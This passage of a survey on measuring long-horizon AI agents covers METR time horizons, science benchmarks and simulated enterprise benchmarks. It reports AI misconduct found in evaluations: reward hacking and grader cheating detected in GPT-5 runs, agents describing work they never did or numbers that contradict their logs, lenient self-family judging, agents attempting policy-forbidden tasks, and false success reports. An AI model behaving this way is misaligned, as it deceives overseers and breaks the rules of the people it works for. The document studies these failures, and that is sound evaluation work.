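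This close to the ceiling, the horizon depends as much on the shape of the fitted curve as on the model's results on long tasks. In a March 2026 note on its assumptions, METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though no result had been made worse. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten its slope and push the 50% point toward longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

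A few tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, which includes a problem that Opus 4.6 always solved and the previous model, Opus 4.5, never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the jump shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

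In the same month, METR corrected an error in its own fitting procedure. A penalty had flattened every curve, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added a warning to its public chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from this period, called for tasks of 16 hours to 5 days. It also objected that METR did not test models in Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses that many programmers use and that it credited with much of the practical progress in 2025. METR lists both among the harnesses it chooses from when it prepares an evaluation.

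### The November 2026 update

METR released new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and they warn in the full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks estimated to take humans much longer, as well as open-ended tasks that no program can grade.

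Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays from the technology publication The Information that, on the tasks with checkable answers, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year. The doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the 89 and 131 days that METR had already measured for different starting dates, so it isn't clear evidence of a further acceleration.

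The new suite's longer tasks extend the maximum task length it can test, but according to Faisal, most of its human times are still estimates. Timing four experts on a week-long task would take a month of skilled labor, so a listed time of "a week" is largely an informed guess.

The open-ended tasks test judgment where no quick check is available. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. There was some progress, as every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", though METR still would not have used its designs. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

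There are few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. They also have no equivalent of the logistic curve, because a person's verdict on an evaluation design can't be converted into hours. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and longtime critic of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results.

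Week-long tasks also raise a question Cotra had asked in March, whether many long projects are collections of shorter tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people because each action depends on everything before it, but a month-long software project can usually be divided, and a team often finishes it faster. If many long projects are like this, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by delegating the parts. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would need, rather than a single person.

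### Errors in the human times

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human times used to calculate it. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that seem longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, so a model that passes them gets too much credit. METR simulated this effect by adding more noise and extrapolating backwards. On average, this reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, but the method is so uncertain that METR can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

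Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR uses only successful human attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer. METR (2026), a January list of the method's limitations by one of its main authors, defends this choice on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

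The doubling time is much more stable, and changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations. If every human time is too long by a factor of two, so is every model's horizon, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length can distort the trend, and even then the effect is small over the whole history. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so overestimating the longest ones by a factor of two would add only one doubling to those 13.

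The same error matters more over shorter periods. On Time Horizon 1.1, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, which is only 2.4 doublings. If the times for long tasks were twice too high, a large part of that growth would disappear. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human times. ErnestScribbler points to a related bias that cannot be detected in the public data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, it underestimated the length of those tasks and therefore the rate of growth.

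The measured length of a task also depends on who counts as an expert. METR times people who, like the agents, have never seen the project before. It therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would need less time.

### Human time and difficulty

Even perfect timings would not show whether a task that takes people twice as long is harder for a model, or by how much. Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a technique from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from who answered what correctly. They applied it to METR's 228 tasks and let the relation between difficulty and human time bend where the data required it, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

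The relation between the time a task takes people and its difficulty for models is close to a straight line over most of the range. It is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for models than tasks that take a few minutes. Improving the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. A curved fit predicted success on unseen task families better than a straight one. It changed the results most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's original confidence intervals.

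This weakens the interpretation of the chart more than its use as a record of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that their estimates of each model's overall ability, once rescaled, almost matched METR's horizons. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability on the suite while labeling it in minutes and hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth. But the relation may not stay straight for longer tasks, and it could have another flat or steep stretch among the week-long tasks of the November suite.

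Outside METR's suite, human time can be a poor guide to difficulty. METR found only a weak relation between human time and success on questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, does not correlate with how often a model succeeds. METR's list of limitations says the reason for this is still unclear.

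Variation in difficulty among tasks of equal length matters especially at high success rates. If a model passes 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task, its success rate can be at most 20 percentage points higher on an easier one-hour task, but up to 80 points lower on a harder one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR ignores this asymmetry and overstates its 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. METR's own tests of alternative curves, however, gave 80% horizons up to twice as long as the published ones. METR had not yet tried a model in which a task's difficulty for an AI can differ from the time it takes a human. Until these estimates agree, the 80% horizon is a much weaker basis for decisions than the 50% horizon, even though it is closer to what most users need.

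Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR cannot estimate horizons at that level of reliability. Estimating a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% on tasks of any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Gaming the grader

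A model can also pass a task without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a gap in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR therefore uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of reward hacking in the runs. Several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary.

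These checks are one reason an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day. The checks matter most near the top of the range, where there are only a few dozen long tasks and a few undetected cheats could noticeably raise a leading model's horizon. A model good enough to pass long tasks is probably also better at finding loopholes.

Training can inflate scores without any cheating. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer passes a check, so they can train on any task that a program can grade. METR concedes that, to avoid overestimating real-world performance, it would have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' own, which is hard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers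 have targeted both fields, and answers in both are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up similarly on work that is harder to verify.

### What the suites cover

HCAST, RE-Bench and the short tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They leave out most business work and laboratory science, and the horizon measured on them doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. METR also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

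Even within software, the tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. They are self-contained, have precise instructions and end in a result that a program can check. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the overall quality of their work instead of using automated tests. METR (2026) reported in June that agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress is easy to verify, but are significantly weaker at challenges that require strategic judgment or an understanding of adversaries. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam calculates that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart.

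The suite that METR described in January had no tasks in which an agent works with a person over several exchanges, although most projects that last months involve colleagues. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that an agent can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works alone. METR says there is no right answer as to which it means, because its tasks don't distinguish between the two.

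## Science benchmarks built from published studies

Published research is a ready source of long tasks in fields that METR's suites barely cover. Scientists have already done the work, often over months, and have released their data and a result that a grader can compare with an agent's. To turn a study into a task, a designer picks a claim, gives the agent the data behind it, usually without the method, and checks whether the agent reaches the same conclusion.

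*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie et al., 2026) describes two precursors to these benchmarks. DiscoveryWorld, from 2024, had agents make discoveries in a virtual environment, where both people and agents took about 100 to 1,000 steps per task. PaperBench, from 2025, gave agents up to 36 hours to replicate machine-learning papers, but their performance mostly leveled off after the first hour. Both tested models that are now out of date. The current evidence comes from benchmarks that test 2026 agents on real research data.

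### From a published claim to a graded answer

*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 21 tasks built from five single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. The studies cover melanoma, immune cells in tumors, embryos with both human and monkey cells, lung tumors in aging mice, and the lungs of people who died of COVID-19.

The designers, who work at the company LatchBio, first try to reproduce a paper's claim from the data the agent will receive, and drop the claim if they can't. Then they write a short question, add the background an analyst would need, remove identifying labels where necessary and let the agent choose the method. The agent answers in a structured file with a fixed vocabulary, such as names of cell states and genes and the direction of a change, so that a program can grade a scientific conclusion without interpreting prose. The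 vocabulary includes plausible wrong answers. The designers also read runs by several models to find faults in the task.

One task uses data from an experiment in which biologists added human stem cells to monkey embryos. Cells signal to each other when one makes a molecule, called a ligand, and another picks it up with a matching receptor. The agent has to work out how the human cells and the surrounding monkey cells signal to each other, and whether a single family of signals dominates.

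The agent starts with the activity of each gene in each cell, a table that matches monkey genes to human ones, reference data on embryo development, and lists of known ligand–receptor pairs. A sound analysis selects human and monkey cells of the same type from the same embryos, converts the monkey genes to their human equivalents, and tests which pairs are more active than chance would explain. It tests signals from human to monkey cells and from monkey to human cells separately, then groups the significant pairs by family.

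The number of significant pairs in each family depends on how many pairs the database lists for that family, so the family with the highest count may not have the highest proportion. In an invented example, the database lists 200 pairs for family A and 20 for family B, and 40 pairs from A and 10 from B are significant. A has four times as many significant pairs, although only a fifth of its pairs are significant, compared with half of B's.

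In the real data, many pairs are significant in both directions, and no family clearly dominates once the agent accounts for direction and the makeup of the database. A correct answer therefore names no dominant family. The grader reads only the answer file. Graders in scBench-Long check that the required fields contain accepted terms, allow listed synonyms, and fail any answer that includes a biologically incompatible claim. Only 2 of 50 runs passed this task. Agents often chose the largest group of raw interactions, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each failed all six of their attempts.

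### Scores and failures in cell biology

Across 17 combinations of model and harness, 125 of 1,068 runs passed (11.7%). Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had the highest pass rate, at 16 of 63 runs (25.4%). It passed 8 of the 21 tasks at least once, but only 2 in all three attempts. Five tasks had no passing runs, while the easiest had 26 out of 51. GPT-5.5 passed 10 of 63 runs in each of two harnesses, but not on the same tasks.

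SpatialBench-Long, an earlier benchmark from the same company, produced even lower scores. It was introduced in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) and has 24 tasks on data that also record where in a tissue each measurement comes from. Three systems tied for first place, each passing 8 of 72 runs (11.1%). Experts attempted tasks to help find flaws, but the paper doesn't report their pass rate, so it isn't clear how far these scores fall short of human performance.

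These runs are short. Koch and colleagues report 4 to 65 minutes per task for scBench-Long and 2 to 45 minutes for SpatialBench-Long. The tasks are hard because they require a series of analytical choices, and a wrong choice at any step can invalidate the conclusion.

Failed runs often contain much correct work. In both benchmarks, four LLM judges scored runs on decisions that any good analysis has to get right, such as comparing the right groups of cells. On scBench-Long, failed runs averaged 58.7% and successful ones 75.9%. The judges agreed closely, but only 47 of the 106 runs in their top-rated tenth passed. Ai2's *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern on a wider set of scientific tasks, where an agent often completed 60 to 70% of the required steps and still failed to finish.

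Diks, Yang and colleagues found that agents often relied on familiar biology over the data. In the melanoma tasks, agents identified tumor-fighting immune cells by well-known markers such as CD39 and PD-1. For this data, they needed instead to combine physical contact between immune and tumor cells with evidence that the immune cells had multiplied from a common ancestor. In another task, the designers swapped two labels in the data to see whether agents would notice. Many relabeled the result to match the expected biology, or followed the data part of the way and then overgeneralized.

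Agents also mistook association for cause. One task compared tumor cells attached to immune cells with tumor cells found on their own. An immune-response program was more active in the attached cells, but this activity could have caused the contact, resulted from it, or only appeared higher because of stray genetic material from the attached immune cell. Since the researchers sampled the cells after they had paired up, the data cannot show which explanation is correct. No system passed, because models kept treating the association as evidence of a mechanism.

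Reviewers read 75 SpatialBench-Long runs. In 12, the agent missed important information about the samples, and in 10 it compared the wrong groups. Only 3 failed because of computing or data-handling problems. The reviewers had picked the runs to cover different kinds of outcome, so these numbers don't show how common each failure is, but they suggest that writing working code is rarely the main obstacle.

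### BixBench3 supplies the method

Intermediate steps are hard to grade when a benchmark leaves the method open. Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues considered grading them, but found that specifying the steps could reveal the intended path or bias the analysis. In BixBench3, Koch and colleagues at the research company Edison Scientific instead give the agent the method, and a program compares the agent's files from each stage with those from the original study.

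The benchmark has 20 tasks, each based on a different paper, with 138 graded files in total and an average of 67 GB of raw data per task. One task concerns a worm, *C. elegans*, in which researchers had disabled the gene *TCER-1*. The agent receives raw genetic sequences from normal worms and two mutant strains, and must determine which genes and small regulatory molecules became more or less active. The instructions specify the programs to use, many of their versions and settings, and the thresholds for calling a change significant. The agent must produce 14 files, beginning with tables of counts and ending with lists of genes whose activity rose as the matching small molecules declined, or the reverse. It must also document its methods and disclose any step it skipped or replaced.

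A typical file is a table with genes as rows and samples as columns. The grader scores the rows, columns and values each from 0 to 1 on how closely they match the published table, then multiplies the three scores. A file passes if the product is at least 0.8, so one with scores of 0.95, 1.00 and 0.90 passes with 0.855. The task score is the share of files that pass.

To set this threshold, Koch and colleagues had domain experts rate 25 files from 1 to 5, where 4 meant that the differences did not change the main interpretation. Files rated 4 or higher had an average score of 0.80, which became the pass mark. Because 0.80 is an average, the grader probably fails some files that the experts would accept. The 25 files also all came from one model, GLM 5.2.

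On Edison Scientific's BixBench3 (2026), the average run took 6.8 hours, 695 turns and 102 million tokens, and cost $43. The longest runs reached the 24-hour limit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models in the August paper, with 0.48. By October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had taken first place on the public leaderboard with 0.523.

Koch and colleagues report that agents do worse on longer chains of analysis. The pass rate was 0.36 for files one or two steps from the raw data and 0.24 for files at least three steps away, though the pattern is less clear when the results are broken down further.

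| Steps from the raw data | Files | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 3 or more | 38 | 0.24 |

Differences in how strictly the grader treats each kind of file are a more likely explanation for these pass rates than errors building up along the chain, which would give the first step the highest pass rate. These differences make it hard to isolate the effect of length. The steps are also not the same as depth in Huang and colleagues' sense, because the instruction specifies so much of the analysis in advance that an agent could write large parts of it as one script. BixBench3 clearly tests endurance and the handling of large data, since the average score is 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of data and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB.

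For the failure analysis, GPT-5.5 labeled each run with up to ten kinds of mistake. Stopping early and repeating a failed command were about twice as common in the lowest-scoring group as in all runs. Models with more labels scored much lower (rank correlation −0.92), but GPT-5.5's input included a summary of the grades, so part of this correlation comes from the labeling method. Formatting errors are simpler and can be identified without a judge model. Claude Opus 5 renamed columns and made other formatting errors in three tasks, and came seventh with a score of 0.41. Without those three tasks, it would have come second.

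### Other valid answers

A grader that accepts only one published result will mark other valid answers wrong. LatchBio acknowledges that a dataset can support several conclusions and that published claims don't always reproduce. Both of its benchmarks therefore narrow each question until only one answer fits, and accept any method of reaching it.

In one SpatialBench-Long task, the agent has to find the parts of a lung tumor most closely related to its metastases and name the gene programs that are more or less active there. The accepted answer includes low oxygen and fibrosis, a form of scarring. Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, exclude collagen deposition, which they consider plausible but insufficiently supported after trying several analyses. But fibrosis consists largely of collagen deposition, so a biologist could reasonably dispute this exclusion. The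 designers expect that stronger models may find valid solutions they did not foresee, and they keep notes so that they can revise the answer keys.

*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) provides some evidence that different methods can lead to the same answer. Agents repeatedly searched a database for porous materials that store methane. They used different strategies but found the same upper limit on storage, near 200 cubic centimeters of gas per cubic centimeter of material. A separate calculation covered part of the database and confirmed that the agents' reports included the nine best structures in that part. The agents also shared errors that came from their common inputs, so agreement among several agents doesn't prove that an answer key is right. Most biological conclusions have no comparable calculation to check them against.

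BixBench3 largely avoids the dispute by prescribing the method. Otherwise, an agent could fail for choosing a valid alternative. The benchmark still inherits any mistakes and vague descriptions in the source papers. Another option is to simulate the data, so that the designers know the true value they put in. GeneBench-Pro does this for 129 problems in genetics and medicine, each of which requires 3 to 13 dependent statistical decisions, according to Koch and colleagues. OpenAI says in *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* that the benchmark aims to test judgment, including whether a model revises its assumptions and recognizes when a result is ready to act on. Like simulated companies, simulated data are somewhat less realistic.

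### Answers in the training data

A model may also have seen the original paper in training. Two of the five studies behind scBench-Long appeared in 2021, so current models have probably seen their findings. Its designers remove identifying labels and change some of the data, as in the task with swapped labels. Many SpatialBench-Long tasks use unpublished results or are structured so that memory alone is unlikely to be enough. In BixBench3, a language model reviews requests for web access outside an approved list and refuses those that could reveal the original paper or its results. This review doesn't prevent the agent from using what it already remembers, but few models could reproduce a table of thousands of measurements from memory.

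The low pass rates suggest that models cannot solve these tasks from memory alone. In the cell-biology runs, information models had learned from the literature often led them to the wrong answer. Neither LatchBio paper reports a direct test, which would involve giving models the questions without the data and counting the correct answers.

### Physics, chemistry and materials

Outside biology, physics has the most benchmarks of this kind. For *PRBench* (2026), researchers at Peking University chose 30 published papers and asked agents to reproduce their computational results. The best system scored 34%, and no system reproduced a paper from start to finish. Agents often understood the method but failed to match the published numbers.

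In *FrontierPhysics*, You, Ke and colleagues (2026) object that an agent given the paper already has the research question and much of the solution. Their 56 tasks come from 42 physicists, who each turned their own research into a brief like one a supervisor would give at the start of a project. The physicists report that the original projects took about 270 days on average. Only 18 of the tasks are based on papers their contributors have published, which reduces the risk that models remember the answers. The agent has to review the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper.

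A run passes only if its numerical results are right and it meets every essential criterion, such as scientific validity. It then gets a quality score from criteria *i* that experts rated in advance for importance, with weights *w* from 1 to 10. A reviewer agent gives each criterion a mark *s* of 0, 1 or 2:

quality = 100 × Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / (2 Σ *wᵢ*)

A run that fails any essential check scores zero. The best of 26 configurations passed 46 of 168 runs, or 27%. Physicists who read runs by GPT-6 Astra attributed most failures to loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, rather than gaps in knowledge or errors in execution. Reviewers of draft tasks also found tolerances so tight that agents with a correct physical model failed. The biology benchmarks have the same problem.

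*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference answers. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to papers in fields such as quantum computing, computational chemistry and materials science. For each follow-up, they listed the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. The agents received these conditions and the original paper with its code and data, and worked for an average of about 14 hours.

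None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Most often, the agent described work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its logs. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of 15 problems, more than any other agent, but it was also the judge. You et al. found that Claude Opus 5.5 graded models from its own family more leniently, so similar leniency may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's lead. Requiring submissions to meet every condition is also strict, although Lee et al. stated all the conditions in advance.

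Progress can be fast when tasks are shorter and a program can check the result. The Terminal-Bench team released 70 tasks from five areas of science in August 2026, selected from 920 proposals. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 30% of them. On a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%. On BixBench3, the same two models differ by only about one percentage point. Part of the contrast comes from task selection, because the Terminal-Bench reviewers deliberately chose tasks that were hard for the models of the time. Errors and unstated choices in the source papers may also limit how high any agent can score on BixBench3.

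Chemistry and materials science have less coverage. *MatOS* (2026) used 12 tasks in chemistry, energy and materials from ResearchClawBench, a broader collection that experts derived from published papers. Climate research has hardly any coverage. Terminal-Bench-Science includes only eight Earth science tasks, and in one of them, the agent must classify how lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drain.

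### Parts of research that the tasks cover

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the graders check | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialBench-Long | Question and data | Conclusion | 8 of 72 runs |
| scBench-Long | Question and data | Conclusion | 16 of 63 runs |
| BixBench3 | Question, data and method | Files from each stage | Average score of 0.52 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | A defined piece of scientific work | Files, code or proofs | 68% of runs |
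| FrontierPhysics | A supervisor's brief, sometimes with data | Numbers and a paper | 46 of 168 runs |
| *Into the Unknown* | A paper, its code and data, and a direction | A new paper, code and logs | 0 of 135 submissions |

Together, these benchmarks cover data analysis and the reproduction of known results well, at least in biology and physics. FrontierPhysics adds literature review and writing. In You and colleagues' comparison of 11 science benchmarks, it is the only one that fully grades how an agent handles the literature.

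In all of these benchmarks, people choose the research question. Even in *Into the Unknown*, where agents often have to decide which experiment would test an idea, the idea comes from a scientist. Koch and colleagues state that success on BixBench3 does not show that an agent can decide which analyses are worth doing. The Terminal-Bench team wants agents to do time-consuming technical work, and leaves research questions, hypotheses and the interpretation of results to scientists.

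The benchmarks also omit physical experiments. The biology tasks begin after the laboratory work is finished, and Lee and colleagues selected only papers whose experiments run entirely on a computer. An agent therefore never has to notice a contaminated sample in time to replace it, or decide which measurement to spend the remaining budget on.

These benchmarks also don't follow a project as it changes over months. BixBench3 stops after 24 hours. *Into the Unknown* has no time limit and restarts agents up to five times to improve their submissions, but the agents review their own work. The physicists whose studies FrontierPhysics is based on had most of a year, on average, to learn from failed attempts and change direction, while the agents get a single brief at the start.

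## Enterprise benchmarks in simulated workplaces

Unlike analyzing research data, enterprise work changes the records an agent uses, and other software may react to those changes. An agent that reassigns a laptop or closes a support case can therefore do damage that outlasts the task, so benchmark designers often test such work in a simulated workplace.

*TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early example, used US occupation statistics to find common jobs, excluded those that involve a lot of physical labor, such as nursing, and settled on a simulated software company. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) instead collects individual pieces of professional work, and human experts grade the results. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark that includes healthcare and finance work, reports that GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations.

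### Tables, tools and rules

Most business software keeps its records in a relational database, a set of tables whose rows refer to one another. A row in the table of support cases, for example, contains a customer number that identifies a row in the customer table. If an agent creates a case with a customer number that doesn't exist, the case isn't linked to any customer.

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 164 such tables. Most of the researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT support and other internal services. The agent acts through 512 tools, which are functions such as "find a contact" that replace the forms and buttons an employee would use. The 1,150 tasks cover customer service, human resources, IT support, email, calendars, team workspaces and file storage, and some combine several of these. Experts wrote the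 tasks, solved them in the simulated company and recorded each step.

In one task, the agent has to check a customer's case about Windows Server 2022, attach the right help article if it is missing and email the customer a proposed solution. The instruction doesn't include the email address, so the agent must follow the case to a contact, the contact to a user account and the account to an address. Company policy also requires the agent to label the article "suggested" if an automated search found it, "resolution" if it proved useful after the case was resolved, and "applied" otherwise. In the recorded run, the agent found the article by automated search but labeled it "resolution", then gave up on the email because it had no address.

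A verifier then queries the database. One query counts the rows labeled "suggested" that link this case to this article, and another counts the notifications sent to the right address. Other checks can test whether the agent changed things it should have left alone, such as permissions. The agent may complete the task in any way, but the task passes only if every check passes. Tasks have 5.3 checks on average and up to 44.

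Some simulated workplaces also include simulated users, as in τ-bench, which Malay and colleagues mention. In their own benchmark, the agent works alone from one request and a set of policies. Each task starts from a prepared state and ends when the agent stops, whereas in some other simulations an agent runs a business for months of simulated time.

### Why agents fail in EnterpriseOps-Gym

In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of the tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis then ran most of the tasks in its own harness, and its *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in July with 51%. In early December, Claude Fable 5 still led the company's live leaderboard, *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, even though it included newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the remaining tasks are that hard or some of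 their checks are faulty.

Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks. If checks failed independently, it would complete about 29% of tasks with the average 5.3 checks (0.79^5.3). It completed 51%, so its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Many of these are in departments with strict policies. The average success rate was 26% in human resources and 28% in IT support, compared with 58% for email.

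Malay and colleagues tried to find out whether agents fail because they plan badly or because they carry out good plans badly. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four ways on the three departments with the most rules:

| Setup | Customer service | IT support | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| Agent follows a plan written by the same model | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
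| Same, with a separate agent for each subtask | 16.2% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Agent follows an expert's plan | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |

The experts' plans raised success rates far more than any automatic method did. Even Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from 3.8% to 37.2% success on customer service tasks. Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck. But the experts' plans also explain how the policies apply to each case, so some of the gain may come from having the policies interpreted correctly. Sonnet 4.5 also still failed two-thirds of the IT tasks when given an expert's plan, so planning is not the only problem.

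Splitting the work among several agents removed about half of the benefit of planning in IT support and all of it in the other two departments. Malay and colleagues say this is because each step depends on the state left by earlier ones. The result counts against the hope, discussed with METR's week-long tasks, that agents can manage long projects by delegating the parts.

Success also falls with task length, from about 35% on tasks that take an expert 4 steps to just under 20% on 16-step tasks among the closed models. If errors at each step were independent, the decline would be much steeper, because a 35% success rate over 4 steps implies 77% per step and only 1.5% over 16 steps (0.77¹⁶). Many short tasks must therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with the number of steps, such as a misread policy. Task length also varies by department, averaging 6.2 steps for email and 12.1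 for customer service, so stricter rules in customer service may account for part of the decline.

In the main results, each agent gets only the tools its task requires, so the total of 512 tools matters less than a reader might expect. When Malay and colleagues added up to 15 irrelevant tools that looked useful, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before.

Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, for instance because a policy forbids the request or the user's account is inactive. The agent should decline and leave the records unchanged. The best model in the March evaluation did so 53.9% of the time, and several others reached 50%, a difference of about one task. An agent that attempts such tasks half the time would be risky in a real company, where someone would have to find and reverse its changes.

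### Side effects the agent cannot see

EnterpriseOps-Gym gives the agent the policies that apply. Real business systems also contain automatic rules that users aren't told about. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around these rules, using a developer version of ServiceNow's software. It contains more than 4,000 business rules, which typically change one value when another changes, and 55 workflows, which carry out longer sequences of actions when a condition is met.

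Two of these workflows can interact badly. Suppose an employee has clearance level 3 and three devices, and an agent must assign two more, D and E, without exceeding the employee's clearance. Both require level 3, so the request looks safe. The agent assigns D, and the system confirms it. The employee now has more than three devices, so one workflow lowers the clearance to level 2. This triggers the other workflow, which removes every device above level 2, including D. The agent then assigns E, and the system confirms that too. The agent reports success, although D is gone and E exceeds the employee's clearance.

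The benchmark has 50 tasks of this sort, which average 13 steps. Gupta and colleagues gave agents either the ordinary replies from their tools or those replies plus an audit log, which lists every database change with the old and new values. In one example, an operation on a support ticket produced 88 log entries across four tables.

Gupta and colleagues calculate two scores for *N* tasks. The first is the share of tasks *u* in which the agent reached the goal, *G*(*u*) = 1. The second excludes runs that violated a constraint, *V*(*u*) = 1:

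success under constraints = (1/*N*) × Σ *G*(*u*) × (1 − *V*(*u*))

| Model | Goal reached, ordinary replies | Also no violation | Goal reached, with audit log | Also no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With ordinary replies, most runs that reached the goal broke a rule on the way. A benchmark that checked only the goal would have scored Gemini 3 Pro at 38% instead of 6%. The audit log raised every model's score, but each percentage point is only half a task, so GPT-5.1's sevenfold improvement was from 1 task to 7. Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, from 2 tasks to 15.

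Missing information explains only part of the failures. Even when Sonnet 4.5 could see every change, about half of its successful runs violated a constraint. In separate tests, models predicted which changes an action would cause with less than 30% accuracy. Gupta and colleagues conclude that agents need an internal model of how the system reacts. In their error analysis, they also attribute 73.5% of errors to a simpler problem, which is confusing a readable name, such as a username, with the identifier the database uses.

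Companies can't simply give agents the log, because logging is expensive and access is often restricted. In the benchmark, providing the log doubled Sonnet 4.5's cost per task, from $1.79 to $3.60. Without it, an agent can look up a record again after changing it. In the device example, checking the employee's clearance before assigning E would be enough. The tasks therefore test both whether an agent can predict side effects and whether it checks its own work. All four models date from late 2025, and current ones may do better.

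### Grading against an expert's procedure

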